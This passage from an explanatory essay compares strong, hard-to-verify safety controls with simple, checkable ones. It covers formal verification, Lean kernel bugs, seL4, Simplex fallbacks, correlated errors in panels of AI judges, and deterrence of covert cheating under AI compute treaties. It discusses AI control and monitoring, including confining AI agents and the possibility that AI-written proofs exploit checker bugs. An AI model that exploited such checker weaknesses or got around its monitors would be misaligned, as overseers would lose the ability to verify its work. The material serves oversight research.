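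This explains the concealment well but is harder to turn into a remedy. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. Even then, the new staff would know less about Boeing's software than the people who wrote it. As Nguyen describes the general problem, overseers who are closer to an industry understand it better, but the public has less reason to trust them.

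Some of the errors also had little to do with pressure. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react because those assumptions did not account for the several alarms that a faulty sensor could set off at once. The assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, so an independent reviewer who accepted the guidance might have approved the same analysis.

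The FAA's behaviour after the first crash is the hardest part to blame on Boeing. In December 2018 the agency's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to a failure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing. Specialists were needed to produce the estimate, but a minister or a passenger could have understood it, and might well have disagreed with the FAA about whether the risk was acceptable.

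China's regulator grounded the MAX within a day of the second crash. It pointed out that both aircraft were newly delivered and had crashed soon after take-off. The FAA waited two more days, until it had satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two flights.

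## The case for a strong control with a small check: machine-checked proofs

The FAA relied on Boeing partly because checking its software independently would have taken almost as much expertise as writing it. But many results are much easier to check than to produce. People who hold the third position therefore think that having to choose between a strong control and a checkable one is often a sign of bad design. They want engineers to deliver the strong control with enough evidence that a small check is sufficient.

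### Certificates

Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try dividing it by the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. Anyone told that 8,051 = 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, which is evidence supplied with a result to make it much easier to check than to produce. The checker doesn't need to know how the finder got them or whether the finder is honest.

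Not every claim has such a short certificate. Anyone can confirm that a circuit can fail by repeating one test in which it failed. But most safety claims are that something never happens, and a list of passed tests doesn't show that a circuit never fails, because an untested input might still make it fail. A circuit with a 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

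A mathematical proof can cover every case at once. For example, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) shows that two even numbers always have an even sum, although nobody could test every pair. A proof can therefore serve as a certificate that something never happens, but it may be very long. (Zero-knowledge methods go further and let someone demonstrate a claim without revealing the evidence for it.)

### How formal verification works

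Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated requirement, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Suppose engineers want to verify the circuit in the AI treaty example, which stops a chip after a set number of calculations, L. They begin with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Here, the specification is that the chip never completes more than L calculations.

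The engineers then write a model, a mathematical description of how the circuit behaves. In the model, a counter starts at 0. Before each calculation, the circuit checks whether the counter is below L. If it is, the circuit allows the calculation and adds 1 to the counter. Otherwise, the circuit stops the chip.

The proof is short. The counter starts at 0, which is not above L. The circuit adds 1 only when the counter is below L, and adding 1 to a whole number below L gives at most L. So the counter never passes L, however long the chip runs. A small program called a kernel, or proof checker, confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic or earlier steps.

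Proofs about real systems are much longer, but the people who rely on them don't have to read them. If a step is wrong, the checker should reject the proof, whether a professor, a student or an AI model wrote it.

The checker itself belongs to the trusted base, the parts of a system that must be right for a check to mean anything. One standard for this is the de Bruijn criterion, which a system meets if it produces complete proofs that a separate checker can verify, and the checker is small enough for a person to inspect. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who began one of the earliest proof-checking systems in the 1960s.

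### Can the checkers be trusted?

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the proof system most popular among mathematicians. In July 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel led it to accept a false proof. The proof was an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an old claim about sequences of whole numbers, published by Ramana Kumar. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it.

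De Moura (2026) explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two checkers had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one expression, and the old version of nanoda would accept that expression because of its own bug. If each checker let through one false proof in a thousand (an invented figure) and their errors were independent, only one in a million would get past both. But someone who wants to cheat can search for a proof that exploits both bugs, so the errors are no longer independent.

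Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that a second, independent checker had never proved useful. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel let through, and he compared using one to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He favours an older design in which the programming language allows only the kernel to create theorems, so nobody has to store the whole proof for a second check.

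De Moura's report, two days later, contained some evidence against Paulson's view. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can stop some attacks, but not how often one helps in ordinary use, because the mistakes came from a deliberate search.

Lean's developers also began to verify the checkers themselves. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a checker called con-leche. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that con-leche's method cannot accept a false theorem, as long as the set theory behind it is consistent. Bugs could still enter through the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner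 had AI translate it into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same method. The two languages' tools are unlikely to have the same bug.

In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But an overseer who accepts proofs from a rival government has to expect deliberate attacks.

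### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the proof fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

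A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out the week before in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Buzzard first asked whether the formal statement means what people think it means. His example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But the code doesn't require the numbers to be positive, so the statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. A checker would reject any attempted proof of this false statement, but it would accept a proof of a true statement that wasn't the intended one.

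The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a single line, reproduced in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). In words, if the zeta function equals 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The line uses definitions from Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, including that of the zeta function. Experts had vetted the statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have worded it to suit Alpöge's proof.

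The remaining questions were about the code. Dozens of people compiled it without errors. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checkers written in different programming languages, including con-leche and con-ron, then accepted the proof. They read an exported copy that could not run hidden instructions. Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, also confirmed that the result rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, which are assumptions that a proof may use without justification.

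On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. Six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. People still don't understand the whole argument. Rubinstein's working guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it reduced the theorem to thirteen assumptions it did not prove. Mathematicians can therefore be sure that the hypothesis is true before they can explain why.

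A minister could not carry out these checks alone. They require a powerful computer and someone who can read the formal statement and its definitions. Sutherland estimates that the standard check of the original proof needs about 100 gigabytes of memory. But meeting these requirements is much easier than finding a number theorist who has understood 17 million lines, and people with opposing interests can each run the check on their own machines.

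These people should use different checkers, because a hundred runs of the same checker guard against a dishonest witness or a tampered machine, but not against a bug in the checker.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as possible attempts to mislead. In its strictest procedure, the person who wants the assurance writes the statement to be proved in a separate, trusted file, and a program compares the submitted proof with that file. An overseer of safety controls could likewise write the requirement and leave the supplier to prove it.

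### An operating system with a proof

A proof about a safety control has to match the physical world, unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is only about numbers. The best-known attempt to verify a practical system of this sort is seL4, an operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker, is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program.

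*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. A short abstract specification lists what each request to the kernel should do, but not how. A more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team proved that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification does only what the abstract one allows. So any limit on the kernel's behavior that they prove for the abstract specification also holds for the C code.

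Verification exposed many defects that testing had missed. Students' projects and work on another version had exposed 16 before the team began verifying the C code in earnest. Verification exposed another 144, many of them simple mistakes such as typos. Some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The original seL4 proof had 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, for 7,500 verified lines of C. The work specific to seL4 took about 11 person-years. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. He adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, so engineers have a strong reason to put the critical functions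 in a small component and verify only that.

*What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4's developers, lists what users still have to trust: about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor, about 1,200 lines that start the system, and the hardware. Users must also either trust any device that can write to memory directly or verify the software that operates it. They don't have to trust the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, on processors where a separate tool checks its output.

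This list gives an overseer specific things to check, and some of them require no knowledge of logic. An engineer can read 340 lines of code, and a guard can keep strangers away from the machine. Other items are much harder to check. Huang's problem of confirming what is inside a chip remains, and Heiser accepts that faulty or physically manipulated hardware voids the guarantees.

In 2021 DARPA, the US defence research agency, invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone protected by seL4, and none succeeded. This is some evidence beyond the proof, because it tested the real machine as well as the model. But it was a single trial, so it shows little about how seL4 would hold up against attackers with more time and money.

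### Proving the wrong thing

Critics object that a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, which may not capture safety. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that a cynic could say their proof shows the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They replied that people are more likely to notice a mistake in the abstract specification because it uses simpler concepts and is about a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation.

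That is a real gain, but the specification still has about 4,900 lines, compared with one line for the Riemann hypothesis. A minister would need specialists to judge whether it describes a secure system. The team also proved that the specification protects secrets, prevents unauthorised changes and keeps resources available, but each of these properties needs a formal definition too. The proof about secrets, for example, doesn't cover timing, so a program might still leak a secret through its response time.

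Heiser explains that more proofs can't close this gap completely, because people's expectations of a system are informal and nobody can prove that a formal statement matches an informal expectation. Somebody has to read the statement and think about what it leaves out.

Even mathematicians, who have unusually precise expectations, can fall behind in reading formal statements and the definitions they depend on. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI had never claimed it did. He also cites a verified classification of the finite simple groups, a large family of algebraic objects. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully.

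In the treaty example, the proof about the counter doesn't show that L is low enough or that nobody can reset the counter with a voltage pulse. An official who sees only the word "verified" may think the proof shows both.

### AI with provable guarantees

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this approach to AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof certificate showing that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. Where certainty is impossible, the certificate can put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

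For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how electricity flows through the lines, and the specification could require that no line carries more than its rated current. The overseer would need good reasons to believe the description of the grid and would have to decide whether avoiding overloads is enough, but would not have to understand the AI's reasoning. This approach is much harder to apply to an AI that answers the public's questions, because nobody has a formula for which answers will lead a person to do harm.

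Andrew Dickson argued against such proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also in 2024. He pointed out that proofs are about symbols, while the threats that matter most involve things like human bodies and societies, which we can't model or measure precisely enough. He also thought that, although anyone can recheck a proof about numbers at home, a proof about a physical device would be of little use unless someone kept inspecting the device to make sure it still matched the model.

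Defenders can answer that aircraft engineers also use imperfect models, and that a guarantee with stated assumptions is better than none because critics can at least challenge an explicit world model. This seems right for power grids and, in principle, elsewhere, but the argument doesn't provide a usable model of how people respond to advice.

Later work has removed much of another obstacle, the labour of writing proofs. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI can verify software too. In *Lean*, a talk given that March, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input.

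Making proofs easier to produce does not narrow the specification gap. A programmer who looked for faults in software verified with Lean found two, both outside the code that the proofs covered. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs.

Companies often prove properties of a model of their software, then use ordinary testing to check that the product matches the model. Amazon's cloud business proves security properties of a model of Cedar, its language for deciding who may access what. It then runs the model and the production code on the same inputs and compares the results, according to Lean's website. The tests can miss a difference between the two, so this is weaker than a proof about the production code itself.

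At present, the most practical parts of an AI system to prove correct are probably the components around the model. Heiser describes an operating system built on seL4 in which most parts have fewer than 500 lines of code, and early studies suggest that automatic tools can verify parts of that size. Such components could confine an AI agent to the files and network connections that its operator has allowed. Proving that they do so would not require anyone to specify good judgement. But the agent could still do harm through a connection it was allowed to use.

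### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can also leave the complex system unverified and switch to a simple one when something goes wrong. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, called Simplex, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His example is a student who must sort a list quickly and never get the order wrong. The student can verify a slow method but not a fast one, so he runs the fast method and passes its output to the slow one, which finishes almost at once if the list is already in order and sorts it if not. Another small verified program stops the fast method from altering the items.

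The same idea works for machines. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a small monitor checks whether a simpler backup controller could still bring it to safety. The monitor switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup couldn't recover. Sha's example from aviation was the Boeing 777, whose complex new flight-control software had a backup based on the older 747's.

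Suppose an AI drives a train towards a barrier, and the simple controller only applies the brakes. A train moving at v metres per second that slows by a metres per second every second needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a = 5, that is 40 metres. (These brakes are better than most real trains have.)

The monitor has to take over before the remaining distance falls to 40 metres. If it checks every half-second and the AI can accelerate by up to 2 metres per second every second, the train could travel another 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 44.1 metres to stop, so the monitor has to take over if less than 54.35 metres remain. An overseer can check this rule with school physics and test the brakes on a track, without knowing anything about how the AI drives. A paper record does a similar job for voting software.

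Simplex fails when the rule depends on a false assumption. If the track is icy and the brakes slow the train by only 1 metre per second every second, the train would need 220.5 metres to stop from 21 metres per second. The monitor would follow its verified rule and the train would still hit the barrier. A faulty speed sensor could have the same effect. A bad sensor can also make an automatic intervention itself dangerous, as the 737 MAX crashes showed.

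The complex system must also be unable to interfere with the monitor or the brakes. If they share a computer, an operating-system kernel such as seL4 can keep them apart, as long as its assumptions about the hardware hold. And the monitor must not be so cautious that it keeps stopping the train for no reason, or the operators will be tempted to switch it off.

Some dangers leave no safe state to return to. Cutting the power to a data centre is a simple fallback for stopping an AI model, but it does nothing about a stolen copy or about weapon instructions that a user has already read. The monitor would have to act before either happened, and nobody has an equivalent of the braking formula for calculating when.

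## When the weaker control protects more: a model with numbers

When engineers can't reduce verification of a strong control to a small check, an overseer still has to choose between trusting the control without verifying it and using a weaker one they can verify. Simple arithmetic shows what this choice depends on.

Let s be a control's strength (the share of the harm it prevents if it works). Let q be the probability, backed by reasons the overseer can state, that the control is genuine, meaning installed and working as promised. Any other control counts as a sham, even if its maker acted in good faith. If a sham prevents nothing, then

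expected protection = q × s.

Suppose a simple control has a strength of 0.60, and an overseer who has checked it is 95% sure that it is genuine. Its expected protection is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. (All figures in this model are invented.) If q is the overseer's probability that a stronger control is genuine, and that control has a strength of 0.95, its expected protection is 0.95q. This is more than 0.57 only if q exceeds 0.60. An overseer who is 50% sure the stronger control is genuine should therefore choose the weaker one, and an overseer who is 80% sure should choose the stronger. Two people who agree about the strength of both controls can still disagree about which to use because they differ about q.

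The threshold also depends on how well the overseer can check the simple control. For a limit on AI chips across a whole country, 95% is optimistic because part of the count is an estimate. If q for the simple control is only 0.80, its expected protection falls to 0.48, and the strong control protects more once its own q exceeds about 0.51.

### False confidence

A fake safety control can be worse than none if people rely on it. In 2013 a London court jailed James McCormick for ten years for selling fake bomb detectors. The BBC's *James McCormick guilty of selling fake bomb detectors* reports that he had sold more than 6,000 of them in Iraq and that police said he had modelled them on a novelty golf ball finder. Schneier, in *The Doghouse*, cited a report that nearly every Iraqi police checkpoint had one and that officers normally used it instead of searching vehicles. According to the South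 China Morning Post's *Jail for Briton who sold fake bomb detectors to Iraq*, British Army officers told the court that truck bombs had passed through such checkpoints and then killed civilians in Baghdad.

The detector was a wand that was supposed to swivel towards explosives. Anyone could watch it move, but that didn't show whether it worked. A better test would have been to line up some cars, hide explosives in a few of them, and ask an operator to find them, which also requires no knowledge of physics.

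To include false confidence in the model, suppose that a sham leads the overseer to permit riskier activity, which adds 0.3 of the original harm. Then

expected protection = q × s − 0.3 × (1 − q).

If the loss is the same for both controls, the simple one now scores 0.57 − 0.015 = 0.555. The strong one scores 1.25q − 0.3, which is higher only if q exceeds about 0.68. If q is below 0.24, the strong control is worse than no control.

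The threshold keeps rising as false confidence does more damage. If a sham doubled the original harm, q would have to exceed 0.78. Overseers may also relax more when they believe a control is nearly perfect than when its limits are obvious, which would raise the threshold further.

### What a specialist's approval is worth

An overseer who can't inspect the strong control can ask a specialist to do it. How far approval should raise q depends on how often the specialist passes shams. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

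odds after approval = odds before × (share of genuine controls passed ÷ share of shams passed).

Suppose the overseer starts with q = 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. Approval from a strict reviewer who passes 98% of genuine controls and 20% of shams multiplies those odds by 4.9, which raises q to 0.92. Approval from a lenient reviewer who passes the same share of genuine controls but 90% of shams multiplies the odds by only 1.09, which raises q to 0.72. It would take 19 lenient reviewers with independent errors to match one strict reviewer.

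If a second strict reviewer also approves the control, and the two reviewers make their errors independently, q rises to 0.98. If they always make the same errors, the second approval does not change q.

| Who approved the strong control | q | Expected protection, allowing for false confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| One lenient reviewer | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| One strict reviewer | 0.92 | 0.85 |
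| Two strict reviewers with the same errors | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Two strict reviewers with independent errors | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The simple control scores 0.56 on the same measure, so the strong control does better in every row, though only slightly in the top two. Which reviewer gives approval matters more when the overseer starts with q = 0.5. Approval from the strict reviewer raises q to 0.83, well above the threshold of 0.68, while approval from the lenient reviewer raises it only to 0.52.

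Real reviewers usually share some of their errors, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace scarce specialists with a panel of AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence in each pair implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had made their errors independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

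Kohli summarised this with a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, nine models are worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Choosing models from different companies may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. A model tends to approve another model's wrong answer if it would have given the same answer itself, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

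These experiments did not involve safety hardware, so the figure of 2.2 for nine reviewers may not apply to a security chip. But they give an overseer a reason to look for reviewers who would fail for different reasons, such as one who reads the chip's design and another who tries to break into the finished device. The overseer still has to find competent people for both jobs, using the kinds of evidence Goldman listed.

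### Cheats who fear detection

The calculations so far treat q as fixed, but some shams are deliberate, and a supplier who expects inspectors to find a sham may decide not to make one. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied opponents who are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught. They thought this describes many companies and governments, for which getting caught would be too embarrassing. Protection against attackers who will do anything is possible but takes a lot of computation, so Aumann and Lindell settled for a guarantee that the honest side has at least a certain probability of detecting any attempt to cheat. They called this probability the deterrence factor.

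In one of their methods, the first party prepares, say, ten scrambled copies of a calculation. The second party picks nine at random, opens them to check that they are correct, and uses the tenth. A single doctored copy goes undetected only if it is the one left unopened, so the deterrence factor is about 0.9.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies this idea to treaties on AI. A covert cheat holds back if

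chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter cheating if the cheater keeps the gain even when caught. If detection also cancels the gain, a chance above about 17% is enough. Aumann and Lindell compare the difference to whether a bank robber has to give the money back.

A check that misses most shams can therefore still be useful. Suppose a test passes 98% of genuine controls and catches only a quarter of the shams. If the test doesn't change what suppliers deliver, a pass raises q from 0.70 to just 0.75. But suppose two-thirds of the shams would have been deliberate and the rest honest mistakes, which no penalty can deter. If the suppliers of the deliberate shams fear the test enough to deliver genuine controls instead, q is already 0.90 before anyone runs the test. A pass then raises it to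 0.92, as high as the strict reviewer did.

A cheat also has less to fear if the evidence is ambiguous. Cankaya notes that a failed check could result from cheating, a random hardware error or a bug in the inspectors' own software. A penalty becomes less likely if the host can plausibly blame a malfunction. But if the inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of computing jobs a day. At five million jobs, with one false alarm per million, they would have to explain five possible violations every day.

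In Aumann and Lindell's original version, the honest side can detect cheating but can't prove it to a judge. Asharov and Orlandi (*Calling Out Cheaters*, 2012) added a certificate that the honest side can publish and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. They argued that cheats fear public humiliation or legal consequences much more than private discovery, so a smaller chance of detection is enough to deter them. This is a further argument for controls that non-experts can check, since a photograph of undeclared chips in a warehouse could persuade many governments, while an anomaly in encrypted records will persuade only those who trust the analysts.

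Even certain detection will not deter a government that expects to gain 100 from cheating and faces a penalty of 50. Attackers can also practise in secret on copies of the equipment, as Cankaya points out, and use only the methods that worked. Tests against clumsy attacks will therefore make a control look more reliable than it is.

### Using both controls

An overseer may be able to use both controls. Suppose q is 0.95 for the simple control and 0.70 for the strong one, and a genuine strong control would stop everything the simple one stops. The simple control can then add protection only if the strong one is a sham. Leaving false confidence aside, the expected protection from using both is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.57, or about 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the strong control alone and 0.57 for the simple one alone.

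This assumes that a defect in one control does not make a defect in the other more likely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates how much this assumption can matter with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times, but if they always fail together, they protect no better than one. The paper compares seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and tentatively concludes that many of them would fail under the same conditions.

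*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that pairing a complex control with a simple one has an advantage over pairing two complex ones. Its example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and can't be assumed faultless. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

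Two complex systems tend to fail in the same difficult situations, so engineers can't just multiply their failure rates. But a system without faults copes with every situation, and whether it has any faults doesn't depend on which situation has arisen. Littlewood and Rushby could therefore multiply the chance that the complex system fails, A, by the chance that the simple one has a fault, B. They then added an allowance, C, for mistakes that affect both, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs:

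chance that both fail ≤ C + A × B.

With their illustrative values of C = 1 in 100,000, A = 1 in 1,000 and B = 1 in 100, the total is 2 in 100,000. Making the complex system ten times more reliable would reduce this only to 1.1 in 100,000, because the shared mistakes would remain.

Adding a control can also do harm if one control can suppress the other. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine and began to lose it in a second because fuel had stopped flowing from the other tanks to the tanks feeding those engines. The aircraft had a separate low-fuel warning, but the pilots never saw it. AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) found that the computer handling warnings had ignored it because at least one of the main fuel computers seemed to be working. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines. Littlewood and Rushby think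 the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, which become more common when either of two systems can trigger one.

People can weaken each other's work too. After the attacks of September 2001, Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Any added guard might be working for the terrorists, and guards may make less effort if they expect their colleagues to act. In his illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If guards miss intruders independently, two guards stop 84% of attacks, five stop 56% and six stop none.

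Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on the assumed numbers. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, five guards stop about 92% of attacks. He also pointed out that a larger force can make guards work in pairs, so a traitor is never alone, and that guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. He knew of no public data on the strength of any of these effects and proposed measuring them in mock attacks.

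The same worry applies to the two controls in the model, since specialists might test the strong one less carefully if they know that a simple one backs it up. The strong control's q would have to fall from 0.70 to 0.25 before the pair protected less than the strong control originally did alone. This wide margin is not reassuring if one control can switch the other off.

### What the numbers leave out

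The formula has no term for people's right to check a control, so it can't settle whether citizens should be able to check an election for themselves. It also averages over good and bad outcomes. A strong control with q = 0.70 has higher expected protection than the simple one, but it leaves a 30% chance of no protection, compared with 5% for the simple control. An overseer trying to prevent a catastrophe could therefore reasonably choose the simple control.

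q is the hardest number to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby admitted that nobody had experience estimating the chance that a system contains a fault, and that they had little idea what values assessors would choose in practice. Non-experts are in a worse position, especially with new technology, but they only need to know which side of the threshold q falls on. An overseer who thinks q is between 0.75 and 0.95 can choose the strong control without narrowing the range. If the range is 0.4 to 0.9, a stricter reviewer is probably a better use of money than a stronger control.

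An overseer also can't use the model to work out how much strength a simple control gives up, and the choice is very sensitive to this. Without false confidence, the strong control needed a q above 0.60 to beat a simple control of strength 0.60, and it would need a q above 0.85 to beat one of strength 0.85. The rates at which lay people and specialists pass shams have to come from outside the model as well, but researchers can measure them by planting faults and counting how many each group finds.

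Even a good measurement of a control's strength can go out of date once the control is in force. People subject to a simple limit have a reason to look for ways to meet it without reducing the danger, so a control with a strength of 0.60 when regulators adopted it may be much weaker a few years later.

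## How much a simple measure gives up: bank capital ratios and AI compute thresholds

Bank regulation offers some of the best evidence on how much protection a simple measure gives up. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, large banks reported figures that gave both a simple and a more elaborate measure of their safety. Many of those banks then failed, so researchers could check which measure had better predicted the failures.

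### Two ways to measure a bank's capital

A bank's capital is the funding that belongs to its owners, which it never has to repay. If a bank has assets of £100 million and owes £95 million to depositors and bondholders, its capital is £5 million. It can lose that much on its loans and still repay everyone.

Regulators compare capital with assets in two ways:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

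risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ total of (each asset × its risk weight)

The 1988 Basel Accord, an international agreement now known as Basel I, set a few fixed weights for bank assets. Business loans counted in full, mortgages at half their value, and the government bonds of rich countries at zero. A bank's capital had to be at least 8% of the weighted total.

Suppose the bank holds £20 million of government bonds, £40 million of mortgages and £40 million of business loans. Its leverage ratio is 5%. Its weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 40 = £60 million, so its risk-weighted ratio is 5 ÷ 60, or 8.3%, and it just passes.

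Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models if regulators approved. If our bank's model halves every weight, the risk-weighted ratio doubles to 16.7%, although the bank's loans and capital haven't changed. The loans may be safer than the fixed weights imply, but an outsider can't tell.

Now suppose the bank still uses the fixed weights but sells its bonds and mortgages and lends all the money to businesses. The risk-weighted ratio falls to 5% and the bank fails the test, while the leverage ratio stays the same.

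| The invented bank | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5% | 8.3% |
| Its own model halves the weights | 5% | 16.7% |
| Fixed weights, all assets moved into business loans | 5% | 5% |

Of the two ratios, the leverage ratio is much easier to check. Two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012), estimated in their speech *The dog and the frisbee* that the number of capital calculations at a large bank had risen in a generation from single figures to several million.

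But the leverage ratio is only as accurate as the bank's accounts. Although anyone can do the division, it takes an auditor to judge whether the assets are worth what the bank claims. Accounting rules also differ between countries. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) points out that US rules let banks offset some derivatives contracts against each other, so the same contracts can produce a different total for a bank elsewhere.

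### Which ratio gave the better warning?

Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. They counted 37 as failed because they later went into resolution (an official procedure for winding up or restructuring a bank) or needed government intervention. The failed banks had started with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a statistically significant difference, but the two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

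A regression gave the same ranking. Each extra percentage point on the leverage ratio was associated with about 31% lower odds of failure (the coefficient was −0.37, and e^−0.37 is about 0.69). An extra point on the risk-weighted ratio was associated with 15% lower odds, a result that could easily have been due to chance.

For 45 of the banks, Haldane and Madouros could also compare measures based on a bank's stock market value. On a scale from 0 (explains none of the pattern of failure) to 1 (explains all of it), the risk-weighted ratio scored 0.02, the leverage ratio 0.18, and market value divided by total assets 0.22. The simple measures did much better than the risk-weighted ratio, but even the best of them left most of the pattern unexplained.

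The result reversed when Haldane and Madouros turned to about 8,500 mostly small US banks, of which 442 failed. In this sample, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio on its own did not. They suggested two possible reasons. Fixed risk weights may work better for small banks with ordinary loans. Alternatively, the leverage ratio may have lost its value as a warning because US regulators already enforced a minimum, which gave banks a reason to hold riskier assets.

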